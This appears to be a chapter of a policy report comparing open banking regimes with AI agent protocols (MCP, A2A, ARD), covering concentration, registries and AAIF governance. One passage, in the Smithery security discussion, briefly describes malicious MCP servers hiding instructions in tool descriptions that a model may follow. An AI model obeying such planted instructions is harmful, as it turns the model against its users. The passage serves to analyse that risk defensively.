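Before banks offered APIs, apps relied on screen scraping. Priya would have given the app her banking password, and it would have logged in as her and copied the figures from the web page. The app could see everything she could, and a redesign of the page could break it. But screen scraping doesn't need the bank's cooperation. It is the kind of adapter that, in Katz and Shapiro's analysis, a small firm can build alone. This gives apps some bargaining power when a bank refuses access or charges a lot for it.

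Screen scraping remains common in the United States, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). AI agents that log in for a customer raise similar problems. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep these agents out of customer accounts.

### The British order and the European directive

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in 2016 that the large banks did not have to compete hard for customers. Only about 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year. The CMA hoped that apps would use people's transactions to find them better accounts, and that other lenders would compete with a customer's own bank once they could see the same data. In February 2017 it ordered the nine largest banks and building societies to open up their current account data.

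The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect in January 2018 and applies to far more institutions. The UK was still a member and wrote the directive into its own law, so smaller British banks have to give access too.

| | UK order (2017) | PSD2 | US rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must open | The nine largest banks and building societies | Every provider of payment accounts that customers can use online | Card issuers, and banks with more than $850 million in assets |
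| What they must open | Current account data; starting payments | Payment account data; starting payments | Data on credit cards and everyday accounts, including what a company needs to start a payment |
| Price | Free | Free, with no contract required | Free |
| Technical standard | One, which the nine banks must use | Left to the industry | Left to the industry |
| Position in late 2026 | In force | In force | Federal agency barred from enforcing it |

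Under PSD2, a company that wants access must register with a financial regulator or get a licence from one. Security rules that took effect in September 2019 require customers to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. A bank may refuse a licensed company only if it has objective evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. Meta, by contrast, can require a messaging company to sign an agreement before connecting to WhatsApp.

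Even with access ordered by law, customers at first had to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected, and many apps lost users who didn't bother. British regulators let apps renew the consent themselves from 2022, and the EU extended the period to 180 days in 2023. Even the original rule was less of an obstacle than WhatsApp's opt-in setting, because Priya can connect her account without having to persuade anyone else.

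### One standard and a body to police it

The nine banks had little reason to hurry, and if each had designed its own interface, app developers would have had to build nine connections. The CMA therefore made the banks pay for a separate body, now called Open Banking Limited, run by an independent trustee whose appointment the CMA approved. The body wrote one standard for data formats and security and set up a directory of licensed companies. It also measured how well each bank's API worked and reported to the CMA, which could issue formal directions to a bank that fell behind.

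This avoided much of what went wrong in the Microsoft case, where the company subject to the order also wrote the documentation. But it gave the trustee a lot of power. The trustee resigned in 2021 after an independent investigation criticized the body's governance and workplace culture.

The EU did not prescribe a standard. Industry groups wrote several, and banks that chose the same one often implemented it differently. A company that wanted to serve customers across Europe had to deal with thousands of banks, which created a lot of business for intermediaries.

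### What changed in the UK

The UK had 16.5 million open banking user connections in December 2025, 36% more than a year earlier, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open banking in 2025*. In January 2022, data from the nine banks showed just over 5 million active users, according to FF News' *Open Banking passes the 5 million users milestone*. A person who connects accounts at three bank brands counts as three connections, so the number of people is lower than these figures suggest.

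In June 2026, Open Banking Limited recorded 40.16 million payments and 2.81 billion API calls, well over a hundred calls for each connection. Open banking payments equal only about 2% of the roughly 2 billion debit card payments people in the UK make each month.

The large banks' share of current accounts has fallen slightly. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks' conduct, found that the four largest held 68% of personal current accounts in 2018 and 64% in 2021. The share held by digital banks such as Monzo and Starling rose from about 1% to 8%. Open banking probably explains little of this, because Monzo and Starling hold their own customers' accounts and attracted people with better apps. Open banking may even make it easier to stay with an old bank, since a customer can add a good budgeting app without moving the account.

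### Evidence from other countries

*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) examines whether open banking policies bring in new companies. It counts venture capital investments in fintechs (financial technology startups) in 21 countries from 2011 to 2021. Because governments adopted open banking in different years, the study could compare fintech investment in a country after adoption with investment over the same period in countries of the same region that had not yet adopted it. It also accounts for investment in other kinds of startups.

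After countries adopted open banking, the number of fintech deals rose by about 36% (0.31 log points) and the amount invested more than doubled (0.87 log points). For the median country, this meant about 7 more deals and $125 million more investment a year.

Some checks support the view that open banking caused the increase. Fintech investment had not been growing unusually fast in the adopting countries beforehand. Startups dealing in digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, which have little use for bank data, saw no increase. But 11 of the 21 countries adopted open banking through PSD2, and the researchers treat them as a single case, which leaves few independent decisions to compare. Venture investment also reflects investors' expectations, and a startup can raise money without taking any customers from banks.

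The same researchers' study of British business lending comes closer to measuring competition. From 2017, a related scheme required nine large banks to share account data for businesses with annual sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues compared businesses on either side of that limit. Those below it became 1.36 percentage points more likely to borrow from a new lender in a given year, when the average likelihood was 5.3%. Most of the new lenders were not banks, and the effect appeared only among customers of the nine banks.

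Businesses that had no earlier loans did not benefit, as one would expect if lenders use the data to find safe borrowers, who often have a loan already. In the researchers' model, lenders also become suspicious of anyone who refuses to share data, including people who only want privacy. When the researchers set the model's parameters using British data, the gains from added competition outweighed the harm from this suspicion for every group of customers.

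### Aggregators and Visa

Most apps pay an aggregator to connect them to banks. The aggregator maintains connections to many banks and offers them through a single API. Plaid is the largest in the United States, while Tink, from Sweden, and TrueLayer, from the UK, are prominent in Europe. An app can often operate under the aggregator's licence instead of getting its own. Britain's common standard made aggregation easier but did not remove the need for aggregators.

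In January 2020 Visa agreed to buy Plaid for $5.3 billion. Plaid was planning a service that would let people pay merchants directly from their bank accounts. The US Justice Department sued in November 2020 to block the purchase, alleging that Visa handled about 70% of US online debit transactions and wanted to remove a future competitor. Visa's chief executive had described the deal as an "insurance policy" against a threat to its debit business. Visa disputed the allegations, but the companies abandoned the deal in January 2021. Three months later investors valued Plaid at $13.4 billion.

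Visa then completed its €1.8 billion purchase of Tink in March 2022, and no European authority blocked it. The British CMA had also cleared the Plaid deal in August 2020, because it expected enough competition to remain in the UK. Plaid was much smaller there, which explains part of the difference. The law probably mattered too, because any licensed company in Europe can demand the same access as Tink, so Visa could not block rivals' access to bank accounts by buying one aggregator. American aggregators had no such right, and a newcomer would have had to build thousands of connections by agreement or by screen scraping.

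Keeping Plaid independent has not yet reduced Visa's lead much. The Justice Department sued Visa again in September 2024, this time for monopolizing debit payments, and alleged that Visa still handled more than 60% of American debit transactions.

Aggregation appears to be highly concentrated, though there are no good market-wide figures. CNBC reported that, according to an internal JPMorgan memo, aggregators made 1.89 billion data requests to the bank in June 2025, of which Plaid made 1.08 billion. Plaid's 57% share alone would contribute 0.33 to an HHI, well above the American threshold of 0.18. These figures cover one bank in one month and measure requests rather than customers. In Europe, TrueLayer said in 2021 that it carried more than half of open banking traffic in the UK, Ireland and Spain.

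When an app switches to another aggregator, its customers usually have to reconnect their accounts, because the banks issued the access tokens to the old aggregator. Many customers won't bother, so an aggregator is in a stronger position than it would be if the connections belonged to the app.

### The American rule and JPMorgan's charges

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gave Americans a right to electronic data about their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue the detailed rule, which barred banks from charging for access, until October 2024. Banking groups sued the same day. A federal court in Kentucky later stopped the CFPB from enforcing it, finding that the rule probably exceeded the agency's authority. An appeal is on hold while the CFPB, under new leadership, rewrites the rule.

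Without waiting for the outcome, JPMorgan sent aggregators a price list in July 2025 that, according to Forbes, would have cost Plaid about $300 million a year, more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reports that fintechs said the charges could put some companies out of business, while the bank said they reflected what it spends on data sharing and security.

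In September 2025, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan. By November, the bank had signed contracts with aggregators that made more than 95% of the requests it received, CNBC reported. JPMorgan had accepted lower prices than it first proposed, and the aggregators had won some concessions on how it would handle their requests.

Other banks have tried to choose the intermediary. *Who owns the customer* (Ahsan, 2025) reports that Wells Fargo and PNC have insisted that fintechs go through bank-backed providers such as Akoya, whose owners include several of the largest American banks. Akoya has argued both that banks should be able to charge for access and that the CFPB should ban screen scraping, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*. There are good security reasons for a ban, but if banks could also charge without restriction, apps would lose the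 one route that doesn't require a bank's agreement.

In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). The agency reportedly wants to let banks charge for requests above a free limit. The usual 90-day review period ended in early November, and no one has reported that the proposal has been published. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on how the charges work.

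State governments may also act. A New York bill would ban charges for data access and cover more kinds of accounts than the federal rule. State officials might also argue that they can enforce the 2024 rule themselves, because the Kentucky injunction binds only the CFPB, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

### Who gains when access is free, and when it has a price

Free access helps apps and their users, but banks bear the cost and presumably recover it from all their customers, including those who never connect an app. Free access also gives aggregators little reason to avoid unnecessary requests. According to JPMorgan's memo, customers prompted only 13% of the requests in June 2025, and the rest came from software that checked accounts in the background. Some of those checks are useful, such as those that warn people before they overdraw.

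Letting banks set a price is a problem because each bank is the only source of its own customers' data. An app that finds JPMorgan too expensive can't buy the same transactions from Citibank. Few people change banks because of what their bank charges an app, so the risk of losing customers puts little pressure on JPMorgan to lower its price. JPMorgan also competes with some of the companies that need its data. Bloomberg reported that the highest prices on JPMorgan's original list were for data used in payments. Payments may carry a greater risk of fraud, but fintech payment services also threaten the fees JPMorgan earns from cards.

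Large banks would gain more than small ones from charging apps for data access. An app can hardly manage without JPMorgan, but it can do without a credit union that has 5,000 members, so the credit union can't charge much. The large backbone networks of the 1990s had the same advantage when they offered smaller networks paid transit instead of free peering.

Charges also favour large aggregators over small ones. Plaid could negotiate a discount and spread the cost over thousands of apps, which a new aggregator could not do. Visa closed its American open banking business in August 2025, while the rules and prices were still uncertain. But free access has not prevented concentration among aggregators. Plaid reached its current size before any large bank charged it, and TrueLayer gained its share in countries where access is free by law.

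The effect of a charge for data access depends on how it is structured. A free budgeting app that checks each customer's account four times a day makes about 120 requests per customer each month. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per request, it would pay 12 cents a month for each customer, which could be most of what it earns from them. A lender that checks an account once before making a loan would pay only a tenth of a cent. If the first 30 requests per customer each month were free, the budgeting app could check once a day and pay nothing. This allowance would discourage wasteful requests without shutting out small companies, if the CFPB set it high enough and limited the price of further requests.

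UK banks must provide basic data and payments for free, but they can charge for some services beyond what the law requires. For example, variable recurring payments let a customer approve a series of future payments up to a set limit. Banks must offer these for free when customers move money between their own accounts, but can charge when the money goes to a business. This gives banks a reason to build more than the legal minimum, and an app that needs only the minimum doesn't have to bargain with them. If governments adopted a proposal to copy open banking for the data people build up with AI services, they would also have to decide which access must be free and which companies could charge for.

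## MCP and A2A: how agent protocols work and where their use is concentrated

An AI assistant may need to connect to a calendar, a code repository, a company's stock records or another company's agent, whereas a budgeting app needs one kind of data from many banks. No law requires most of the assistant's connections, and MCP and A2A spread because companies chose to adopt them. Neither protocol sends messages through a central operator, so no one has the position that Meta has in WhatsApp's connections or SWIFT has between banks. A few companies could still gain control through the services around the protocols, such as directories of the tools agents can use.

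### How an MCP exchange works

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that uses both protocols. The restaurant's agent reads its stock records through MCP and orders ingredients from a supplier's agent through A2A.

MCP connects a client to a server. The client is part of the AI application, and the server is a program that opens up a service's functions, in this case those of the inventory system. A server can run on the user's own computer or on the web. Suppose the manager asks how much basil is left:

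1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs. One tool might be "check stock", which needs the name of an ingredient.
2. The application shows this list to its model together with the manager's question. The model picks "check stock" and fills in "basil".
3. The client sends the server a call containing the tool's name and that input.
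4. The server looks up the basil and returns the result, say 400 grams.
5. The application passes the result to the model, which answers the manager or calls another tool.

The server can also reply that it needs more input, such as the manager's confirmation before it deletes a record. The client then repeats the call with that input attached.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025 made authorization optional. Servers on the web that use authorization should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for tokens like the one Barclays issued to Priya's budgeting app. The manager logs in to the inventory system and approves the application, which then attaches a token to its requests. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the list of tools can depend on that token, so a waiter might see only "check stock" while the manager also sees "place order".

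The July 28, 2026 version of MCP made servers easier to run. Previously, a client had to open the connection with a separate request, and many servers then issued a session number that the client had to include in every later request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows a case where one request can now replace three. Each request now states the protocol version and the client's abilities, so any copy of a server can answer it, and a small company can use ordinary web hosting.

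Each request to a server on the web must also name the tool in a header, outside the body of the message. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, gateways between clients and servers can use this header to route and count calls without reading the rest of the message. Companies want this for managing their own traffic, but it would also make it easier for a gateway that serves many companies to learn which tools people use.

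### How an A2A exchange works

The supplier's agent is harder to deal with than a stock database because it may take hours, ask questions or refuse. A2A therefore organizes the work into tasks. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the current version, whose specification the project froze in March 2026.

The supplier publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists what the supplier's agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The restaurant's agent reads the card and sends a message asking for 20 kilos of tomatoes by Friday. The supplier's agent could answer a simple question at once, but for this order it creates a task with its own number and marks it as submitted, then as working.

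If the supplier has no tomatoes of the right kind, its agent marks the task as needing input and proposes a substitute. The restaurant's agent replies under the same task number. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Its output, such as an order confirmation, is called an artifact. The restaurant's agent can check the task from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier an address for notifications. If the restaurant's agent loses the task number, it can ask for a list of its tasks. Earlier versions lacked this feature, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*.

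The restaurant never learns which model, tools or data the supplier's agent used. This protects the supplier's business information and lets the supplier change models without telling its customers, but it also means the restaurant cannot check how the agent arrived at its price.

### What a common protocol saves

Suppose 10 AI applications each need to reach the same 50 services. Without a standard, developers have to build 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With MCP, they build one client for each application and one server for each service, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60 components.

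Newcomers benefit most. An eleventh application would need 50 connectors without the standard, but only one client implementation with it. Google could pay for 50 connectors, but a startup might run out of money before finishing them.

The actual saving is smaller, because a shared message format doesn't standardize how services check who is calling. The MCP announcement reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. The 2026 version calls for each application to publish a description of itself at a web address that any service's log-in system can read, so the application no longer has to register with each service. This should remove some of the pairwise work, though each service still sets its own rules about who may do what.

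### The case that MCP weakens lock-in

In the AI Disclosures Project's *Protocols and Power* (2025), Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss argue that this kind of connection can help prevent AI monopolies. They observe that competing models were becoming easy to substitute for one another. Companies therefore compete through context, which means what an application knows about its user and the task at hand. An assistant with more context gives better answers, which attract more users, who supply more context, and anyone who switches to another assistant has to build up that context again.

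MCP keeps some of that context outside the assistant. If a team's code is on GitHub and its documents are in Google Drive, and both services run MCP servers, any compatible application can read them. The restaurant could switch from ChatGPT to Claude and keep its connection to the inventory system once the manager logged in and approved the new application. Without MCP, the restaurant might have to wait a long time for Anthropic to build a connector to a small company's inventory software.

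By July 2025 there were well over 5,000 MCP servers, and OpenAI and Google had said they would support the protocol. MCP is a vertical connection that gives ChatGPT more tools without letting Claude's users benefit from the number of people on ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore had much less to lose than AOL did when Microsoft tried to connect to its chat network. This makes OpenAI's support compatible with Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even though ChatGPT had far more users than Claude. OpenAI's own attempts to become a platform for developers, through plugins and its GPT Store, had also gone less well than it hoped.

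Moure and colleagues acknowledge that their case has limits, because an MCP server can offer only what the service behind it makes available, and services can withdraw access. Reddit, Twitter and Meta had already closed their APIs or started charging for them. Salesforce (which owns Slack), Atlassian and Notion were limiting access for Glean, a company that searches across a business's applications, while launching competing products.

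Services also withhold the most useful data. Meta personalizes its chatbot with people's Facebook and Instagram histories but does not offer other developers the full profiles. In mid-2025 OpenAI gave developers no way to read what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even if the user agreed. Moure and colleagues also acknowledge that open protocols did not stop Google from becoming the largest provider of mailboxes and browsers.

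Anthropic, which invented MCP, gives the protocol away but has been selective about access to its models. It temporarily cut off direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding application that OpenAI was planning to buy. This suggests why a company would give a protocol away. Anthropic charges for its models, and MCP makes them more useful without making them any easier to copy.

David Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, is among the people thanked for reading or commenting on the article, but it still concludes that MCP will not keep the market open without help.

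### An open-banking rule for AI memory

Moure and colleagues' main remedy is modeled on Europe's open-banking law. With a user's consent, the largest platforms and the major AI companies would have to give licensed developers free access to the user's data through APIs. They would also let people carry an assistant's memory from one application to another. To protect users, they want rules against using intimate conversations for advertising, a right to edit or erase memories, and a private mode for sensitive questions.

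The comparison with banking is useful but imperfect. A transaction has a date, an amount and a payee at every bank, so banks can easily describe it in the same way. But an assistant's context can include code, half-finished documents, years of conversation and guesses about what the user likes. Moure and colleagues accept that somebody would have to define a core set of data for each kind of platform.

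The hardest question is whether users can take a company's guesses about them to another service. A user who tells ChatGPT that she is vegetarian is plainly entitled to take that fact elsewhere, but if a company has worked out from 2,000 conversations that she prefers short answers and tends to buy on impulse, it can argue that its own work produced the profile. European data protection law already lets people move the personal data they have provided to a company, but regulators have read this right as excluding profiles that the company infers.

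MCP could carry the data, but making the access work would also require an institution like Open Banking Limited. An AI equivalent would have to detect whether OpenAI or Google was complying slowly or handing over incomplete data.

AI companies have introduced some portability on their own. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users download their conversations since 2023. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a way to import memories into Claude. The user asks the old assistant to write out what it remembers, then pastes the text into Claude. Google added a similar import tool to Gemini in March 2026. Companies have good reason to offer these tools, because they mostly help win customers from competitors.

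These transfers are one-time copies. Priya's budgeting app can fetch new transactions every day for as long as she allows it, whereas someone who pastes memories into Claude in March gets nothing that ChatGPT saves in April. Copying is good enough for someone switching assistants, but much less useful to someone who wants to use both, or to a small application that needs current information about its user. The copy also contains only what the old assistant writes down, and the user can't easily tell whether anything is missing.

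### What people use MCP for

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) assembled the largest collection of agent tools so far, with 177,436 tools that developers created on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, took them from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers. Stein used automated classification to sort the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, and to match them to occupations in O*NET, a database of the work people do in different jobs.

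Software development tools made up 67% of the collection and 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. About half of the use was in the United States, 20% in Western Europe and 5% in China.

"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could track for 3,854 servers containing about a quarter of the tools. A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool, and one company's automated tests can download the same package hundreds of times. Connecting an assistant to a server on the web requires no download. Many people outside software companies probably use MCP this way, to link an assistant to their email or calendar, so the 90% figure may well overstate the share of programming. The location data come from a package site used mainly in the West, which would make China's share look smaller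 than it is.

The same caution applies to the nearly half a billion downloads a month that the MCP project reports for its main development kits. Request counts would be better evidence, but few companies publish them. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, says in the MCP announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its interactive queries each month. Its customers are mostly programmers too. Even less public data is available on A2A use. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organizations support the protocol, but that doesn't show how many tasks their agents exchange.

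Programmers' heavy use of MCP affects how far the argument about lock-in extends, though it does not mean that a few companies control the protocol. A programmer's context is largely in code files that any tool can read, so changing assistants was never very hard. MCP is much less help to someone whose context is two years of conversations with ChatGPT, and that person is closer to the typical user of an assistant.

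Stein also found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If a coding agent can write a connector in an afternoon, connectors become easy to build with or without a standard, and the larger problem becomes telling good ones from useless or dangerous ones.

### Cloudflare's share of remote servers

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) measured which networks remote MCP servers are on. It tested 179 addresses: all 29 remote addresses in the official MCP registry and 150 from the Smithery directory, chosen to include popular, moderately popular and obscure servers. Only 76 responded, and 65 of those were on Cloudflare's network. The resulting Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is 0.736, about four times the 0.18 threshold above which US regulators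 consider a market highly concentrated.

The figure depends heavily on how Sohail chose the servers. Of the 76 that answered, 56 came from Smithery's registry, and all 56 had addresses on Smithery's hosting domain. They probably all reach the Internet through the same network because of a single decision by Smithery. Sohail does not report the networks separately for each registry, but if all 56 Smithery servers are on Cloudflare, the totals imply that 9 of the 20 servers from the official registry are too.

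| Network | All servers | Smithery (inferred) | Official registry (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| Three networks with 3 servers each | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Two networks with 1 server each | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 76 | 56 | 20 |
| HHI | 0.736 | 1 | 0.275 |

An HHI of 0.275 is still above the American threshold, and Cloudflare's inferred share of 45% is more than twice its share of websites. But 20 servers is a very small sample, and the index gives an abandoned server the same weight as one that handles a million calls a day.

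Sohail also gives a doubtful date for the measurement, June 2025. The official registry did not open until September of that year, and the study used a scanning program that it dates to 2026, so the measurement was probably made in 2026. The reference list is also careless, crediting an earlier study by Guo and colleagues to "A. Doe". The counts may still be right, but other researchers should repeat them before anyone relies on them.

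Even a correct figure would be better evidence of the risk of breakdowns than of control. A fault at Cloudflare could disable many agents' tools at once, which is Sohail's main worry. Cloudflare has less power over a server's owner, because an owner with its own domain can move to another network and keep the same address. Developers on Smithery are less free to leave, because Smithery owns the domain in their servers' addresses and a developer who leaves has to give every user a new address.

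Smithery's position also matters for security. A malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, and a model that reads the description may follow them. Outsiders can check for this only if they can read the server's list of tools. Of the 56 Smithery servers, 53 required a log-in to see the list, compared with 10 of the other 20. Requiring a log-in is good security practice, but it leaves users relying on the host, or on whoever recommended the server, to have checked for hidden instructions.

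### Registries and directories

An MCP client can list the tools on a server only if it already knows the server's address. A2A has the same limitation, since a client must know which website to visit to find an agent card. Whoever supplies these addresses can influence which services get customers.

In 2025 no single registry came close to listing all MCP software. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six MCP marketplaces and found that only about half were valid. The rest included placeholders, copies and abandoned projects. About 42% of the projects appeared in more than one marketplace, but only 7% appeared in four or more. A developer rejected by one marketplace could list a server in another, so none of the six had much power. Users, however, had to search several marketplaces and sort through many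 invalid entries.

Most people will use the list inside their assistant and never visit these marketplaces. Anthropic opened a directory of connectors for Claude in July 2025, and OpenAI began accepting apps for a ChatGPT directory that December. Both companies review what they list. ChatGPT's apps use MCP, so a developer can build one server for both assistants, but still needs approval from each company. If each of the 10 applications in the earlier example required its own review of all 50 services, there would be 500 reviews, even though developers had written only 60 implementations.

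AI companies have good reason to review tools, because a malicious tool can easily mislead a model. But the reviewer may also compete with the developer. OpenAI sells its own research and coding tools, and a company in that position can delay a rival's listing or place it low on the page without breaking any rule of MCP. Claude and ChatGPT let at least some subscribers add an unlisted server by entering its address, but as with WhatsApp's setting for outside apps, an option that users have to find for themselves will bring a newcomer few customers.

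### Agentic Resource Discovery

In 2026 a group of companies proposed replacing hand-picked lists with search. Their draft standard, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), lets a company describe its tools and agents in a catalog file on its own website. Registries crawl these files. An AI application sends a registry a request in ordinary language, such as "find me a flight booking agent", and gets back a ranked list. The application then picks a tool or agent and connects to it directly, using MCP, A2A or another protocol.

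*Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, lists four authors, from Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later draft lists three, from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, according to API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, which adds that these three also decide on changes to the text and that no foundation backs them. However, Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* credits the underlying catalog format to a working group at the Linux Foundation.

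Each result has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the request. Under the draft, applications must not treat this score as a rating of safety or trust. Publishers can supply two to five sample requests to help with matching, and can attach proof of their identity or of a security audit. Applications can limit results to entries with such proof. This is sensible for a hospital, but audits are expensive, and a small developer without one would be left out of the results.

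The draft lets each registry decide how to calculate the score, and operators also differ in what they include. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* states, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already lets its Copilot assistant search either GitHub's curated catalog or a customer's private registry. Microsoft presents this variety as an advantage because a company can combine its internal tools with selected public ones. Branscombe (2026), however, infers in *The protocol proliferation problem* that control over discovery affects which services are easy to find, or possible to find at all.

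Microsoft's comparison with web search can also support the worry that control will become concentrated. Anyone can publish a web page or build a search engine, yet Google has handled around 90% of searches for years. Two of the reasons may also apply to ARD. First, Google uses clicks to improve its results, and the ARD draft mentions usage patterns as a ranking signal, so a registry that handles more requests could give better answers and attract still more requests. Second, Google paid to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, and an assistant's maker will probably choose which registry the assistant searches.

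An agent can easily query three registries at once and merge the answers, which few people do with search engines. ARD supports this by giving all registries the same search interface, and it lets one registry refer a client to another. If assistants used these features by default, a small registry that covered one field well could survive alongside a large general one.

So far there is little to control, because few companies publish ARD catalogs. In July 2026, nine weeks after a draft appeared, API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) checked 37,751 reachable domains and found that nine companies had published a catalog. The domains came from a directory of companies that offer APIs, which are among the most likely to publish one. Of the 11 organizations contributing to ARD, only Hugging Face and Cisco had a catalog on any of the domains tested. Four registries were running, and they referred clients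 only to other indexes run by the same operator. Companies have little reason to publish catalogs while no popular assistant searches for them. Google and Microsoft, whose employees wrote much of the draft, are among the firms that could change this by building ARD search into their assistants.

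## Who governs the agent protocols

Like the ARD draft, MCP and A2A began under the control of the companies that wrote them. Anthropic and Google have since donated the two protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and its Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now manages them. Eight companies hold all but one of the votes on the AAIF's board, and two people make the final decisions on MCP's specification.

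### From competing protocols to one foundation

In 2025 IBM and Google each released a protocol for communication between agents, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol in March and Google's A2A in April. Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation that June, with support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. In August IBM merged its protocol into A2A and joined the committee that steers it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) presents the merger as a sign that the field was moving toward one shared standard. The merger also suggests that a separate standard is hard to maintain, since even a company as large as IBM gave its own up after five months.

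On December 9, 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the newly created AAIF. The same day, Block, a payments company, contributed an open-source agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A moved to the AAIF from elsewhere in the Linux Foundation in August 2026. The AAIF's executive director told Axios that companies want all the layers of agent technology to be open, not just one protocol (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). By late October, the AAIF had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and ten projects (EconoTimes, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives*, 2026).

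The move left A2A's original backers with unequal representation. AWS, Google and Microsoft each have a seat on the AAIF's board, while Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow share one seat with dozens of other companies. The board doesn't write A2A's specification, though, so the imbalance affects budgets and the choice of new projects more than the protocol.

### What a donation transfers

MCP is now legally part of LF Projects, a company within the Linux Foundation, and is subject to its trademark policies. LF Projects must also approve any change to MCP's governance, so Anthropic could not take back control on its own.

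Much else stayed the same. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's rules, contributors keep the copyright in what they write, and the project publishes its specification under a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell it. Competitors could use MCP freely before the donation, because Anthropic had released it as open source in 2024. The project also kept the hierarchy it had adopted in July 2025 for its maintainers, the people who decide on changes.

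In *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*, the Agentic AI Foundation argues that control by one organization is acceptable for a product but a liability for infrastructure, because other developers need to trust that nobody will change a shared standard to suit their own plans. OpenAI says that donating AGENTS.md ensures that no single company controls its direction. No company has more than one vote on the AAIF's board, which supports this claim. But under Nottingham's definition, a small group can also centralize a function, so how the AAIF distributes its votes matters.

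### Votes on the foundation's board

Bucknall and colleagues examined the AAIF's charter and MCP's rules in October 2026. The AAIF sells membership in tiers, and its charter caps the top tier, platinum, at eight members. The same eight companies have held those places since the launch: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and approves new projects. The gold members together elect one more. Silver members, which pay less, have no seat, and neither do associate members, which are non-profits, universities and public bodies. The technical committee, which reviews proposed projects, consists of one member from each of the eight platinum companies. Anthropic's representative chairs it and Microsoft's is co-chair.

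The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes the same arrangement on its membership page, which lists platinum membership, priced at $350,000, as "Not Available". Gold membership costs $200,000 for a company that already belongs to the Linux Foundation. The AAIF has announced more than 40 gold members, so at list prices they pay over $8 million in total and share one seat, while the eight platinum members pay $2.8 million in total and hold eight seats. SWIFT gives more say to the banks that use its network most, but the AAIF's platinum members keep their seats regardless of how much they use the protocols.

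For three years, the charter also lets any platinum member that contributed a project veto charter amendments, new policies, new projects and any increase in the limit on platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. If the three years began at the launch, the veto ends in December 2028, but the eight will still hold eight of the nine board votes.

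Bucknall and colleagues found neither this veto nor a limit on platinum members at two comparable parts of the Linux Foundation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the PyTorch Foundation. The CNCF hosts software for running programs across many servers, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a popular toolkit for building AI models.

| Seats | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
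| Board: platinum | One each, for at most eight members | One each | One each |
| Board: gold | One in total | One per 5 members, up to 3 | One per 3 members |
| Board: silver | None | One per 10 members, up to 3 | One per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Board: others | None | Four, including two elected developers | Two |
| Technical committee | One per platinum member | Eleven, chosen by the board, users, project maintainers and the committee itself | One per platinum member, one per 3 gold members and one per qualifying project |

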